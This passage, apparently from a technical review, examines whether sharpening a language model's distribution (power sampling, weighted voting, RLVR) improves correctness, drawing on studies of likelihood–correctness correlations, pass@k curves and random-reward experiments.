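with $\beta = 1$ and $m = 0.75$ in the main experiments. Using rank gives every question the same dose. The curve flattens at the top, so the most probable sample cannot dominate. The researchers also rescale the weights to average 1 and keep them from falling below 0.75.

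With eight samples, the three most probable have equal weight, only about one and a half times that of the least probable. This difference is almost never enough to overturn even a one-vote lead between final answers. The repair therefore mostly breaks ties, which explains why its scores stay within 1.5 points of the equal vote in all nine settings. It scores higher than the equal vote in five settings, the same in one and lower in three. It avoids the damage from power weights largely by giving up most of the sharpening.

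### Voting inside a power sampler

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote among a particle sampler's final texts instead of drawing one at random. It first merges identical texts, so that copies of one solution count once, and then groups equivalent answers. It groups programs that behave the same way on generated test inputs.

Merging duplicate traces counteracts the penalty on answers reached by many routes. In the example with three correct traces and one wrong one, if the population contains all four, the correct answer wins the vote three to one, however many copies of the wrong trace the sampler made. In the opposite case, with one correct trace and seven wrong ones, the wrong answer wins seven to one.

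The method also changes the copying step by using an existing algorithm called Chopthin, which limits the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest to about 5.8 instead of making the weights equal again. Texts with middling weights are kept unchanged, and low-weight texts are at least as likely to be kept as before.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested both changes on three models and five benchmarks, with 32 texts and $\alpha = 2$. Voting did at least as well as the random draw in 28 of 30 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the original sampler scored 77.0%. Voting alone raised this to 79.4%, the new copying step alone to 78.0%, and both together to 81.4%. With the new copying step, the population contained a correct answer more often in 13 of 15 settings, but the vote improved in only nine, tied in two and got worse in four.

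Some of the improvement only recovers accuracy lost by using the power sampler. With Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, the two changes together raised accuracy from 29.8% to 40.4%, the largest gain in the study, but a single ordinary sample from the same model scored 39.9%. On MATH500, the ordinary sample scored 82.0%, slightly above the full method's 81.8%. Ahmadi and colleagues did not include a vote among 32 ordinary samples, so we can't tell whether sharpening the traces before the vote helped.

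## Measurements of whether likely answers are correct

Sharpening improves a model's answers to a question only if the more likely outputs for that question are correct more often. Zenn and Geiping measured how often this is true for eight decoding methods, 14 open models and six benchmarks. They found that probability is often useful for identifying which questions a model has answered correctly, but usually poor for identifying which of several responses to one question is correct.

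### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

The models are eight versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four versions of Qwen2.5 and two of Olmo3. Half are pretrained base models and half are post-trained, meaning they were trained further after pretraining. The benchmarks are MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, MMLU (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and IFEval (following instructions about the form of a response).

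Four of the decoding methods (low-temperature, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling) adjust each next-token distribution separately, the last three by excluding improbable tokens. Best-of-N and beam search look for the most probable output. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The remaining two methods, the rollout and weighted-particle samplers, approximate the power distribution.

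Zenn and Geiping asked whether probability and correctness go together in four different comparisons:

- Across questions: if a model's answer to one question has a log-probability of −20 and its answer to another has −60, is the first more likely to be correct?
- Within a question: if a model answers the same question 32 times, are the likelier responses more often correct?
- Across the settings of a method: choosing the most probable of 32 samples gives likelier outputs than choosing from 8. Does it also give more correct ones?
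- Across methods: if a power sampler finds likelier outputs than low-temperature sampling, does it also get more questions right?

### How difficulty can create a correlation

Across questions, the correlation between an output's likelihood and its correctness was strongest on MATH500, where it was positive for both base and post-trained models. On the other benchmarks, it was mostly positive for post-trained models but less consistent for base models, whose more likely outputs on IFEval were correct less often. The decoding method made little difference.

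Some of these correlations look stronger than they are. Zenn and Geiping sorted the outputs into ten groups by log-probability and correlated the groups' averages, which removes most of the noise. If accuracy rose steadily from 45% in the least likely group to 55% in the most likely, the correlation between groups could be a perfect 1, while the correlation for individual outputs would be only about 0.06. Their rank correlations for individual outputs showed the same pattern but were less extreme.

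Differences in difficulty alone can create a strong correlation across questions. Suppose that a model answers an easy question and a hard one 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Question | Log-probability | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −20 | 9 of 10 |
| Easy | −30 | 9 of 10 |
| Hard | −60 | 2 of 10 |
| Hard | −70 | 2 of 10 |

Over all 40 responses, the correlation between log-probability and correctness is 0.68. It comes entirely from the difference between the questions, because within each question the more likely responses are no more accurate than the others.

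The covariance identity applies to each question separately, so a little more sharpening would leave accuracy unchanged on both questions. If the four rows were instead 8, 10, 1 and 3 correct out of 10, the overall correlation would still be 0.63, but sharpening would make the model less accurate on both.

### Responses to the same question

To measure the correlation between log-probability and correctness within a question, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and ranked them by log-probability. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, and their average was near zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive.

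The correlation could average zero even if sharpening helps a lot on some questions and hurts just as much on others. This would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that the best exponent differs between questions. But part of the spread in correlations is noise, since with 32 responses a true correlation of zero gives estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

These responses came from distributions that the sampling temperature had already sharpened token by token, so the correlations mainly indicate whether further sharpening would help. They provide little evidence about the first step, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25, which produces most of the gain in many power-sampling experiments.

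The exception for MATH500 matters because much of the evidence for power sampling comes from that benchmark. One would expect gains there if likelier responses to mathematics questions are more often correct, but those gains are weak evidence that power sampling helps in other subjects.

### More probable outputs without more correct ones

Changing a method's settings almost always changed the probability of its outputs, but when the outputs became more likely, accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Zenn and Geiping found no setting that raised both probability and accuracy across models and benchmarks.

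The comparison across methods used sampling at a low temperature of 0.25 as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting, chosen by looking at the scores. Even with this advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline on all the benchmarks. The power samplers reliably found more probable outputs, but these were not always more correct. Accuracy also did not differ consistently between the power samplers and Best-of-N, which fits Talwar and colleagues' argument that the samplers mostly search for likely text.

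The methods that exclude improbable tokens, by contrast, often gave outputs that were less probable but more accurate. This supports the idea that low temperature helps largely by avoiding improbable tokens that make a solution go wrong.

Differences in length could have distorted these comparisons. Averaging the log-probability over tokens changed some individual results, especially for beam search, but did not produce a consistent relationship with accuracy.

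### Why accuracy matters

The correlation across questions was higher where the model was more accurate. Over all combinations of model, method and benchmark, the relationship between accuracy and this correlation had a coefficient of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained models. The correlation within a question also tended to be more positive when more of the 32 responses were correct, although the results varied widely.

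A possible explanation is that log-probability mostly measures how typical a response is for the model. A typical response is probably correct if most of the model's responses to the question are correct, and probably wrong if most are wrong. The evidence is weaker than the number of combinations suggests, though, because the points cluster by benchmark and there are only six.

If the pattern is real, sharpening is least reliable on the questions where a model most needs to improve. Zenn and Geiping tested a simple form of self-improvement. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on outputs from Best-of-N and the power samplers, then evaluated them on held-out questions. Training on power samples often helped on MATH500. Elsewhere the results were mixed, and training on ordinary low-temperature samples often worked better.

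### Weighted votes

The accuracy of a vote that gives likelier responses more weight also depends on the correlation between likelihood and correctness among responses to the same question. In Zenn and Geiping's experiments with low-temperature samples, probability-weighted votes often lost to plain majority votes. Votes over power samples mostly beat plain votes on MATH500 but tended to be worse on GPQA and MMLU. Yang and colleagues also found losses from power-weighted votes.

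In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and varied reasoning tasks. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, the correct response had the higher average probability per token 59.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weighting each response's vote by this average raised accuracy by about 1% in relative terms with five or ten responses.

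The weights may explain much of the disagreement. Per-token probabilities are so similar across responses that weighting votes by them gives nearly the same result as a plain vote, as it did in the original self-consistency experiments. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore amplified the differences between responses, tuning the amount for each model on questions with known answers. A weak signal can help when its influence is tuned this way, whereas weighting by whole-sequence probability often lets one response decide the vote.

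Their other results show why a confidence score needs testing within questions. They asked models to judge their own responses. Simple yes-or-no judgments were the best calibrated of the four scores they tried, meaning stated confidence matched average accuracy most closely. But these judgments picked out the correct response only 52.2% of the time, the worst of the four.

### Longer traces and larger models

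Zenn and Geiping limited outputs to 3,072 tokens and ran the post-trained Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode turned off. When they turned it on, the models often hit the limit before answering, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks. The main results therefore don't cover the long traces that current reasoning models write. They also don't cover models with more than about 8 billion parameters.

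The comparisons across methods also rely on power samplers whose output may be far from the target distribution. The measurements within questions avoid this problem because they use ordinary low-temperature samples.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested larger reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B. Several of its scores come from the model's token probabilities, though none is sequence probability itself. The table shows how often one of these scores, the model's average confidence near the end of the trace, ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question. FrontierScience is a set of olympiad-style science questions, and the other three benchmarks are mathematics competitions.

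| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.5% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.3% | 65.9% | 64.5% | 55.7% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.8% | 58.8% | 46.5% | 75.5% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 49.4% | 62.8% | 66.5% | 64.1% |
| Ministral3-14B | 34.9% | 40.4% | 42.1% | 35.8% |

The relationship between confidence and correctness also varies among the larger models. Confidence often predicts correctness on mathematics, much as it does on MATH500, but on science it is close to chance for two of the models. For Ministral3-14B, the more confident response was usually wrong.

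Iwase and colleagues had more success with a score that doesn't use probabilities. They deleted the last quarter of each response, let the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced correct answers 66.0% of the time and incorrect ones 22.3%. This score ranked correct responses higher in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and was the best of the scores they compared in 15. So a model's samples can contain information about correctness that isn't reflected in its confidence.

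Trace length may account for some of the apparent value of confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a score from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) that measures a model's confidence in the 2,048-token stretch where it was least confident. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model limited to 8,192 tokens, the score ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 58.5% of the time on MATH500 and 62.5% on GSM8K. Preferring the shorter response did better, at 71.5% and 63.6%. After a correction for length, the score was no better than chance.

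Shorter responses also tend to have higher sequence probability, which might explain the positive correlation within MATH500 questions. Zenn and Geiping repeated their other three comparisons with per-token averages, but not the within-question comparison.

### Confidence in the final answer

The probability of the answer itself may be a better guide to correctness than the probability of the whole response, which may be too noisy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond by sampling 64 responses per question from Qwen2.5-7B. For each response, Bahuguna measured how far the log-probability of the chosen option was above that of the next-best option.

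Across all responses, this margin was above 10 for 82.0% of correct responses and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a small but clear difference. Between correct and incorrect responses to the same question, the average difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2. As in the invented example, the margin was therefore informative about correctness across questions but not detectably so within them.

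The model was nearly certain of its final option even when most of its other responses to the question disagreed. On a held-out set of questions, the median margin for such responses was at least 20.4, or odds of about 780 million to one. In terms of the latent-variable model, $p(a \mid x, z)$ is close to 0 or 1, and almost all the uncertainty is about which trace the model writes. The final token's probability doesn't measure that uncertainty, because the trace determines the answer before the model reaches that token.

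### When falling uncertainty tracks correctness

A related question is whether a model is getting closer to the correct answer when it becomes more certain during a trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which it is. Let $H_k$ be the entropy of the model's predicted answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and let $a^\star$ be the correct answer. The assumption is that

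$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a^\star \mid x, z_{\le k})}{p(a^\star \mid x, z_{<k})} \;\Big|\; H_k < H_{k-1}\right] > 0$$

for every step at which entropy can fall. In words, when a step makes the model more certain, it also makes the correct answer more probable on average, as measured by the logarithm.

Their counterexample shows that this need not be true. A model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers. Its next token is equally likely to move the probability of the correct answer to 0.9 or to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases, but the log-probability of the correct answer falls by an average of 0.51.

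The assumption is easier to satisfy if the model already favors the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.8, and the next step raises it to 0.9 three times out of four and lowers it to 0.5 otherwise. Entropy falls only when the probability rises to 0.9, so the assumption holds. Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.2, and the next step lowers it to 0.1 three times out of four and raises it to 0.5 otherwise. Entropy then falls only when the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The correlations depended on accuracy in the same way.

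The researchers did not test the assumption directly, because estimating the average at every step would take too much computation. Instead, they stopped each trace at regular points, generated 16 continuations from each point and recorded the final answers. They then calculated the correlation along the trace between the entropy of those answers and $-\log p(a^\star)$. A positive value means that the correct answer tends to gain probability as uncertainty falls. They tested 16 models, including these:

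| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | Reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction-tuned models usually had higher values than their base versions. In a more controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, and its value rose from negative to positive during training. This is good evidence that training on correct solutions can create the alignment. But training also makes a model more accurate, and a model that is more likely to give correct answers than wrong ones tends to have a positive value for that reason alone. The Qwen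 base models show that a model can have a high value before any instruction tuning.

The −0.77 for the reasoning model probably reflects the token limit more than the model's ability. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped generation at 600 tokens and counted responses without a readable answer as a "null" answer. If a model keeps reaching the limit before answering, it looks increasingly certain of the null answer while the correct answer loses probability.

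In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a preregistered study, Cochran (2026) examined whether uncertainty falls at every step of a trace. In three instruction-tuned models, traces with steadily falling entropy were more often correct than other traces. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in accuracy was 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH500. But only about one trace in a hundred showed this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

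That model scored 34.0% on GSM8K with a 600-token limit on its traces, while Mallappa's 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 86.2% with 8,192 tokens. Cochran also used one trace per question, so easy questions could produce both steady progress and correct answers, just as they can produce both high probability and correct answers.

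## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Power sampling comes within a few points of GRPO on some mathematics benchmarks, so reinforcement learning may do little more than sharpen the base model. But two very different distributions can have the same accuracy, so researchers have also compared which problems models can solve before and after RLVR, measured how probable the new solutions were under the base model, and tested whether a power of the base model's distribution matches the trained model's.

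### Pass@k curves that cross

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared pass@k for base models and their RLVR-trained versions. In mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at $k = 128$. They found similar results in programming and visual reasoning.

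They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others. Scores are in percent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

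Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Three of the five other algorithms tested slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the same problems, so some training improves single answers without reducing the range of problems the model can solve.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose that a base model has a 0.1 chance of solving each of two problems, and that training raises the chance to 0.9 on one and lowers it to 0 on the other.

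| Model | Chance on each problem | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Trained | 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at $k = 7$.

Sharpening can produce almost exactly this pattern. Suppose two problems each have one correct output, with probability 0.1. On the first, the errors are spread over 90 outputs with probability 0.01 each, and on the second, a single wrong output has probability 0.9. Sharpening with $\alpha = 3$ raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.92 on the first problem and lowers it to 0.001 on the second. A model that learned a new method for the first problem and forgot how to do the second would have the same curve, so a crossing shows that some correct solutions became rarer but doesn't show where the gains came from.

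The curves also do not always cross. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RLVR raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still favor sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly every problem and their probes of the network found no improvement in its ability to detect reasoning mistakes. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem benchmark, that drop would be one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

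### Could the base model have written the same solutions?

On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems given enough samples. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model could solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. On the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, it wrote at least one valid reasoning trace for 24, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success.

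Yue and colleagues then measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token and is lower for more predictable text. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME24 problems and computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own range, as we would expect from sharpening. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

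Perplexity is a weak test of that conclusion, even apart from the tiny sample. If a 1,000-token trace contains one step to which the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability, that step makes the trace a million times less likely but raises its perplexity by only 1.4%. A trained model could therefore depend on a step that the base model almost never takes and still produce traces with ordinary perplexity under the base model.

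*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite result for its own method, MaxRL. The trained model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved, and its responses to them had high perplexity under both of those models. Three problems is also a small sample, but the contrast suggests the result depends on the training method.

### GRPO favors likely solutions

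GRPO gives a correct output the same reward whether it is common or rare, but in practice it seems to reinforce the common ones. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) showed this for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a lucky guess gets no reward. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO clearly improved pass@k up to $k = 16$, but at the largest values of $k$, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

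For 800 of the training theorems, the researchers ranked the sampled proofs by probability under the starting model and checked which correct proofs GRPO had made more likely. The more probable a correct proof was at the start, the more often its probability rose, and the rarest correct proofs almost never became more likely. The researchers call this rank bias. It looks like sharpening, whereas the ideal solution to the reward problem raises the probability of all correct outputs by the same factor.

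He and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, since nothing in GRPO's objective favors likely proofs. To counter it, they gave a correct proof a reward of 0.75 if it was the most probable of the 32 attempts, rising to almost 1 if it was the least probable. They also made two passes over each batch instead of one and increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With these changes, training favored the rarer correct proofs, and pass@k rose at large $k$ but fell slightly at $k = 1$ and 2. A fairly small change to the algorithm thus removed much of the resemblance to sharpening. During one pass through the training theorems, the modified method solved 8,065, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the untrained model 7,707.

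### Rewarding correctness and rewarding likelihood

Raising probabilities to a power can't make a rare correct output more likely than a common wrong one, but a reward for correctness can, because it doesn't depend on how likely each output already was. Suppose a wrong output has a probability of 0.1 and a correct one 0.001, so the wrong output is 100 times as likely. Squaring the probabilities makes it 10,000 times as likely, and no higher exponent reverses the order. The reward makes the correct output more likely than the wrong one when $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the base model, is below 0.22.

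Accuracy on a single question can't distinguish the effect of a reward from that of answer-level sharpening. In the library example, a reward with $\beta = 0.5$ and answer-level sharpening with $\alpha = 5.9$ both raise the probability of the correct answer to 0.92. To tell them apart, one has to look at questions with several possible answers or test whether a single exponent fits many questions.

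In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained models on two rewards, using the same reinforcement learning code. One reward was correctness, and the other was the base model's log-probability, which requires no reference answers. The table gives percent accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, for single samples and for votes among 16 samples.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained: single | Vote | Likelihood reward: single | Vote | Correctness reward: single | Vote |
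|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 40.9 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

The likelihood reward produced between 20% and 64% of the single-sample gain from the correctness reward. Training also had to be stopped at the right point, because Llama's accuracy had fallen to 1.9% by the end. The most probable responses were too short, which also made Power-RLOO fail on a base model. When the researchers removed the incentive to end responses early, accuracy on MATH500 reached 45.5% for Llama and 63.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, still below the scores for the correctness reward.

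The votes are informative because answer-level sharpening never changes which answer is most probable, so a large enough vote would return the same answers before and after. The accuracy of Llama's vote on MATH500 rose by 7.7 points with the correctness reward and by 0.3 with the likelihood reward. Reinforcement learning therefore probably changed which answer was most likely on some questions. Part of the increase has other causes, since a vote among 16 responses is less noisy for a sharper model and a trained model may finish more of its responses. On AIME 2025 and HMMT, the vote was as accurate with the likelihood reward as with the correctness reward, but these benchmarks are small.

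Mittal and colleagues also report that power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling for Qwen3-4B. That comparison is doubtful because their sampler should reproduce the base model at $\alpha = 1$, but it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, while ordinary sampling scored 29.5%. Raising the exponent did improve on the sampler's own score at $\alpha = 1$.

### Fitting the trained model as a power of the earlier one

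A more direct test raises the earlier model's probabilities to a power and fits the result to the later model's probabilities. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in chess because a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, while text has too many possible outputs to list.

They trained small transformers on human chess games, then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These traces contain only chess moves. The researchers then used GRPO to train the models on puzzles, with a reward only if every move matched the solution. For each position, they averaged over 128 traces to estimate the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning.

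Let $p_s$ be the earlier move probabilities in position $s$ and $q_s$ the later ones. The researchers found the single exponent $\alpha$ that best turns every $p_s$ into $q_s$, measured by KL divergence, and calculated

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_s D(q_s, p_{s,\alpha})}{\sum_s D(q_s, p_s)},$$

where $p_{s,\alpha}$ is the power distribution of $p_s$ and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The share is 1 if the power fits perfectly and 0 if it does no better than the unchanged earlier model. These are the results for a model with 50 million parameters:

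| Training steps | One exponent for all positions | Share explained | Separate exponents (median) | Share explained (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 3% | 1.12 | 16% |
| 250 | 1.27 | 16% | 1.47 | 42% |
| 750 | 1.35 | 17% | 1.72 | 49% |

The model became sharper on average, but after 750 steps a single exponent for all positions explains only 17% of the change. With a separate exponent for each position, sharpening explains about half the change at a typical position, but this share varies widely, from 8% to 93% across the middle half of positions.

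A second fit, on log-probabilities, gave an exponent of 1.13 and an $R^2$ of 0.56. This $R^2$ is higher than the 17% figure, but the two measure different things. Most of the fit comes from the parts of the model that didn't change, and $R^2$ was higher, at 0.68, after only 50 steps.

Some of the unexplained change is in the order of the moves, which raising their probabilities to a power can't alter. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already ranked first, which may be why pass@16 improved much less than pass@1.

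The 17% figure needs several qualifications. Estimating move probabilities from 128 traces adds noise that no exponent can explain. The comparison also started from the fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one. Most importantly, Shen and colleagues fitted the move probabilities after summing over traces, so they tested answer-level sharpening. Under sequence-level sharpening, the weight of a move also depends on how its probability is divided among traces, so a model could be an exact power distribution over whole outputs and still fail this test.

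It is also unclear how far the result applies to text. Shen and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematics, but only to check whether lower pretraining loss predicts better performance after reinforcement learning, as it did in chess, and they did not fit an exponent. For mathematics questions with short answers, others could run a similar test by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after reinforcement learning.

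### Looking for problems the base model couldn't solve

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning finds new solutions but that pass@k hides them. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems, out of 976 from three benchmarks not used for training. After two passes through the training data, it solved 70 of the 265 at least once.

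Many of these could be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of getting no correct answers in 256 attempts, and may well get one in the next 256. If training hasn't changed the success rate, a single correct answer across both sets of attempts is equally likely to come before or after training. With five correct answers, the chance that all of them come after training is about 3%, but only three of the 70 problems had five or more.

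By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems but could no longer solve 152 that it could solve before. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common, so chance does not explain the losses. The evidence that the model learned to solve new problems is much weaker.

Longer training with the same method raised average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the more optimistic view that long training on unfamiliar tasks can lead to new solutions. It concludes that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing solutions when the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior near the limit of what the model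 can do.

Changing which problems a model learns from is more promising. The rate at which pass@k rises with the chance $c$ of a correct answer is

$$\frac{d}{dc}\left[1 - (1-c)^k\right] = k(1-c)^{k-1}.$$

At $k = 16$, this is about 14 for a problem with $c = 0.01$ and 0.0005 for one with $c = 0.5$. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on hard problems, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also shows. Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a method that ignores problems the model solves in at least half of its attempts. On MATH500, their method raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 75.6% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 96.6%. GRPO raised pass@1 further, to 77.5%, but lowered pass@256 to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, their method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. A model can therefore get most of the usual gain in pass@1 without losing rare solutions.

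In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Since the sample contains no correct solution to reinforce, these updates only make the sampled wrong outputs less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. This is closer to the opposite of sharpening, and it can widen the model's range of solutions without showing it any new ones.

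*KARL* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning did more than sharpen a search agent, a model that looks up information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish the claim. If the base model in the two-problem example had a 0.01 chance of solving each problem instead of 0.1, the trained model would stay ahead until $k = 69$.

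The clearest challenge to sharpening would come from rewarding correct answers on questions where the base model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. If training made the correct answer the most probable, answer-level sharpening could not explain the change. The hard chess puzzles and the improved votes in Mittal and colleagues' experiments come close to this, but neither study was designed to test it.

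### Random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The improvement from random rewards must therefore come largely from abilities the model already had.

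The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The review gives three competing explanations:

- GRPO limits how far each update can change a token's probability, and this clipping may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of computer code.
- The model may have memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
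- Strong models may benefit in general. Proponents of this view calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and they find gains outside the Qwen family.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, and its authors believe that their training data was not contaminated. The prompt may also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem, so the instruction alone can bring out behavior that training then reinforces.

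If memorization explains the gains, they are a form of sharpening toward solutions already in the model's training data. Either way, MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5 models are poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general, and much of the research on sharpening relies on them.

### What the new proofs can show

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for years or decades. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems can't have been recalling them. Sharpening can still produce a proof that isn't in the training data if the base model gives it more probability than the alternatives, but the developers haven't published the base models' probabilities for these proofs.

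Search makes the comparison harder. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is $10^{-50}$. If a checker could confirm each step before the next, the model would need about 10 attempts per step, or 500 in total. A system that uses search can therefore find a proof that its base model would almost never write in one attempt, even if reinforcement learning has added nothing.

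Publishing the probability of each finished proof would help only a little, because any long text has a tiny probability. The comparison needs the total probability of all correct proofs, which is very hard to estimate. It would be more practical to give the base model the same tools, checker and amount of compute as the trained one. If the base model still failed, reinforcement learning must have contributed something that the search could not supply. It would take further measurements to tell whether that was a new method or a much higher probability of using an old one.

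## Errors that more sampling does not remove

A model may get a multiplication wrong on one attempt and right on the next, or it may misread a question the same way almost every time. Voting over more samples corrects the occasional multiplication errors, but it also makes the answer based on the misreading more likely to win the vote.

### The limit of voting

Neither answer-level sharpening nor voting can change which answer is most probable. With unlimited votes, accuracy on a benchmark is therefore the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

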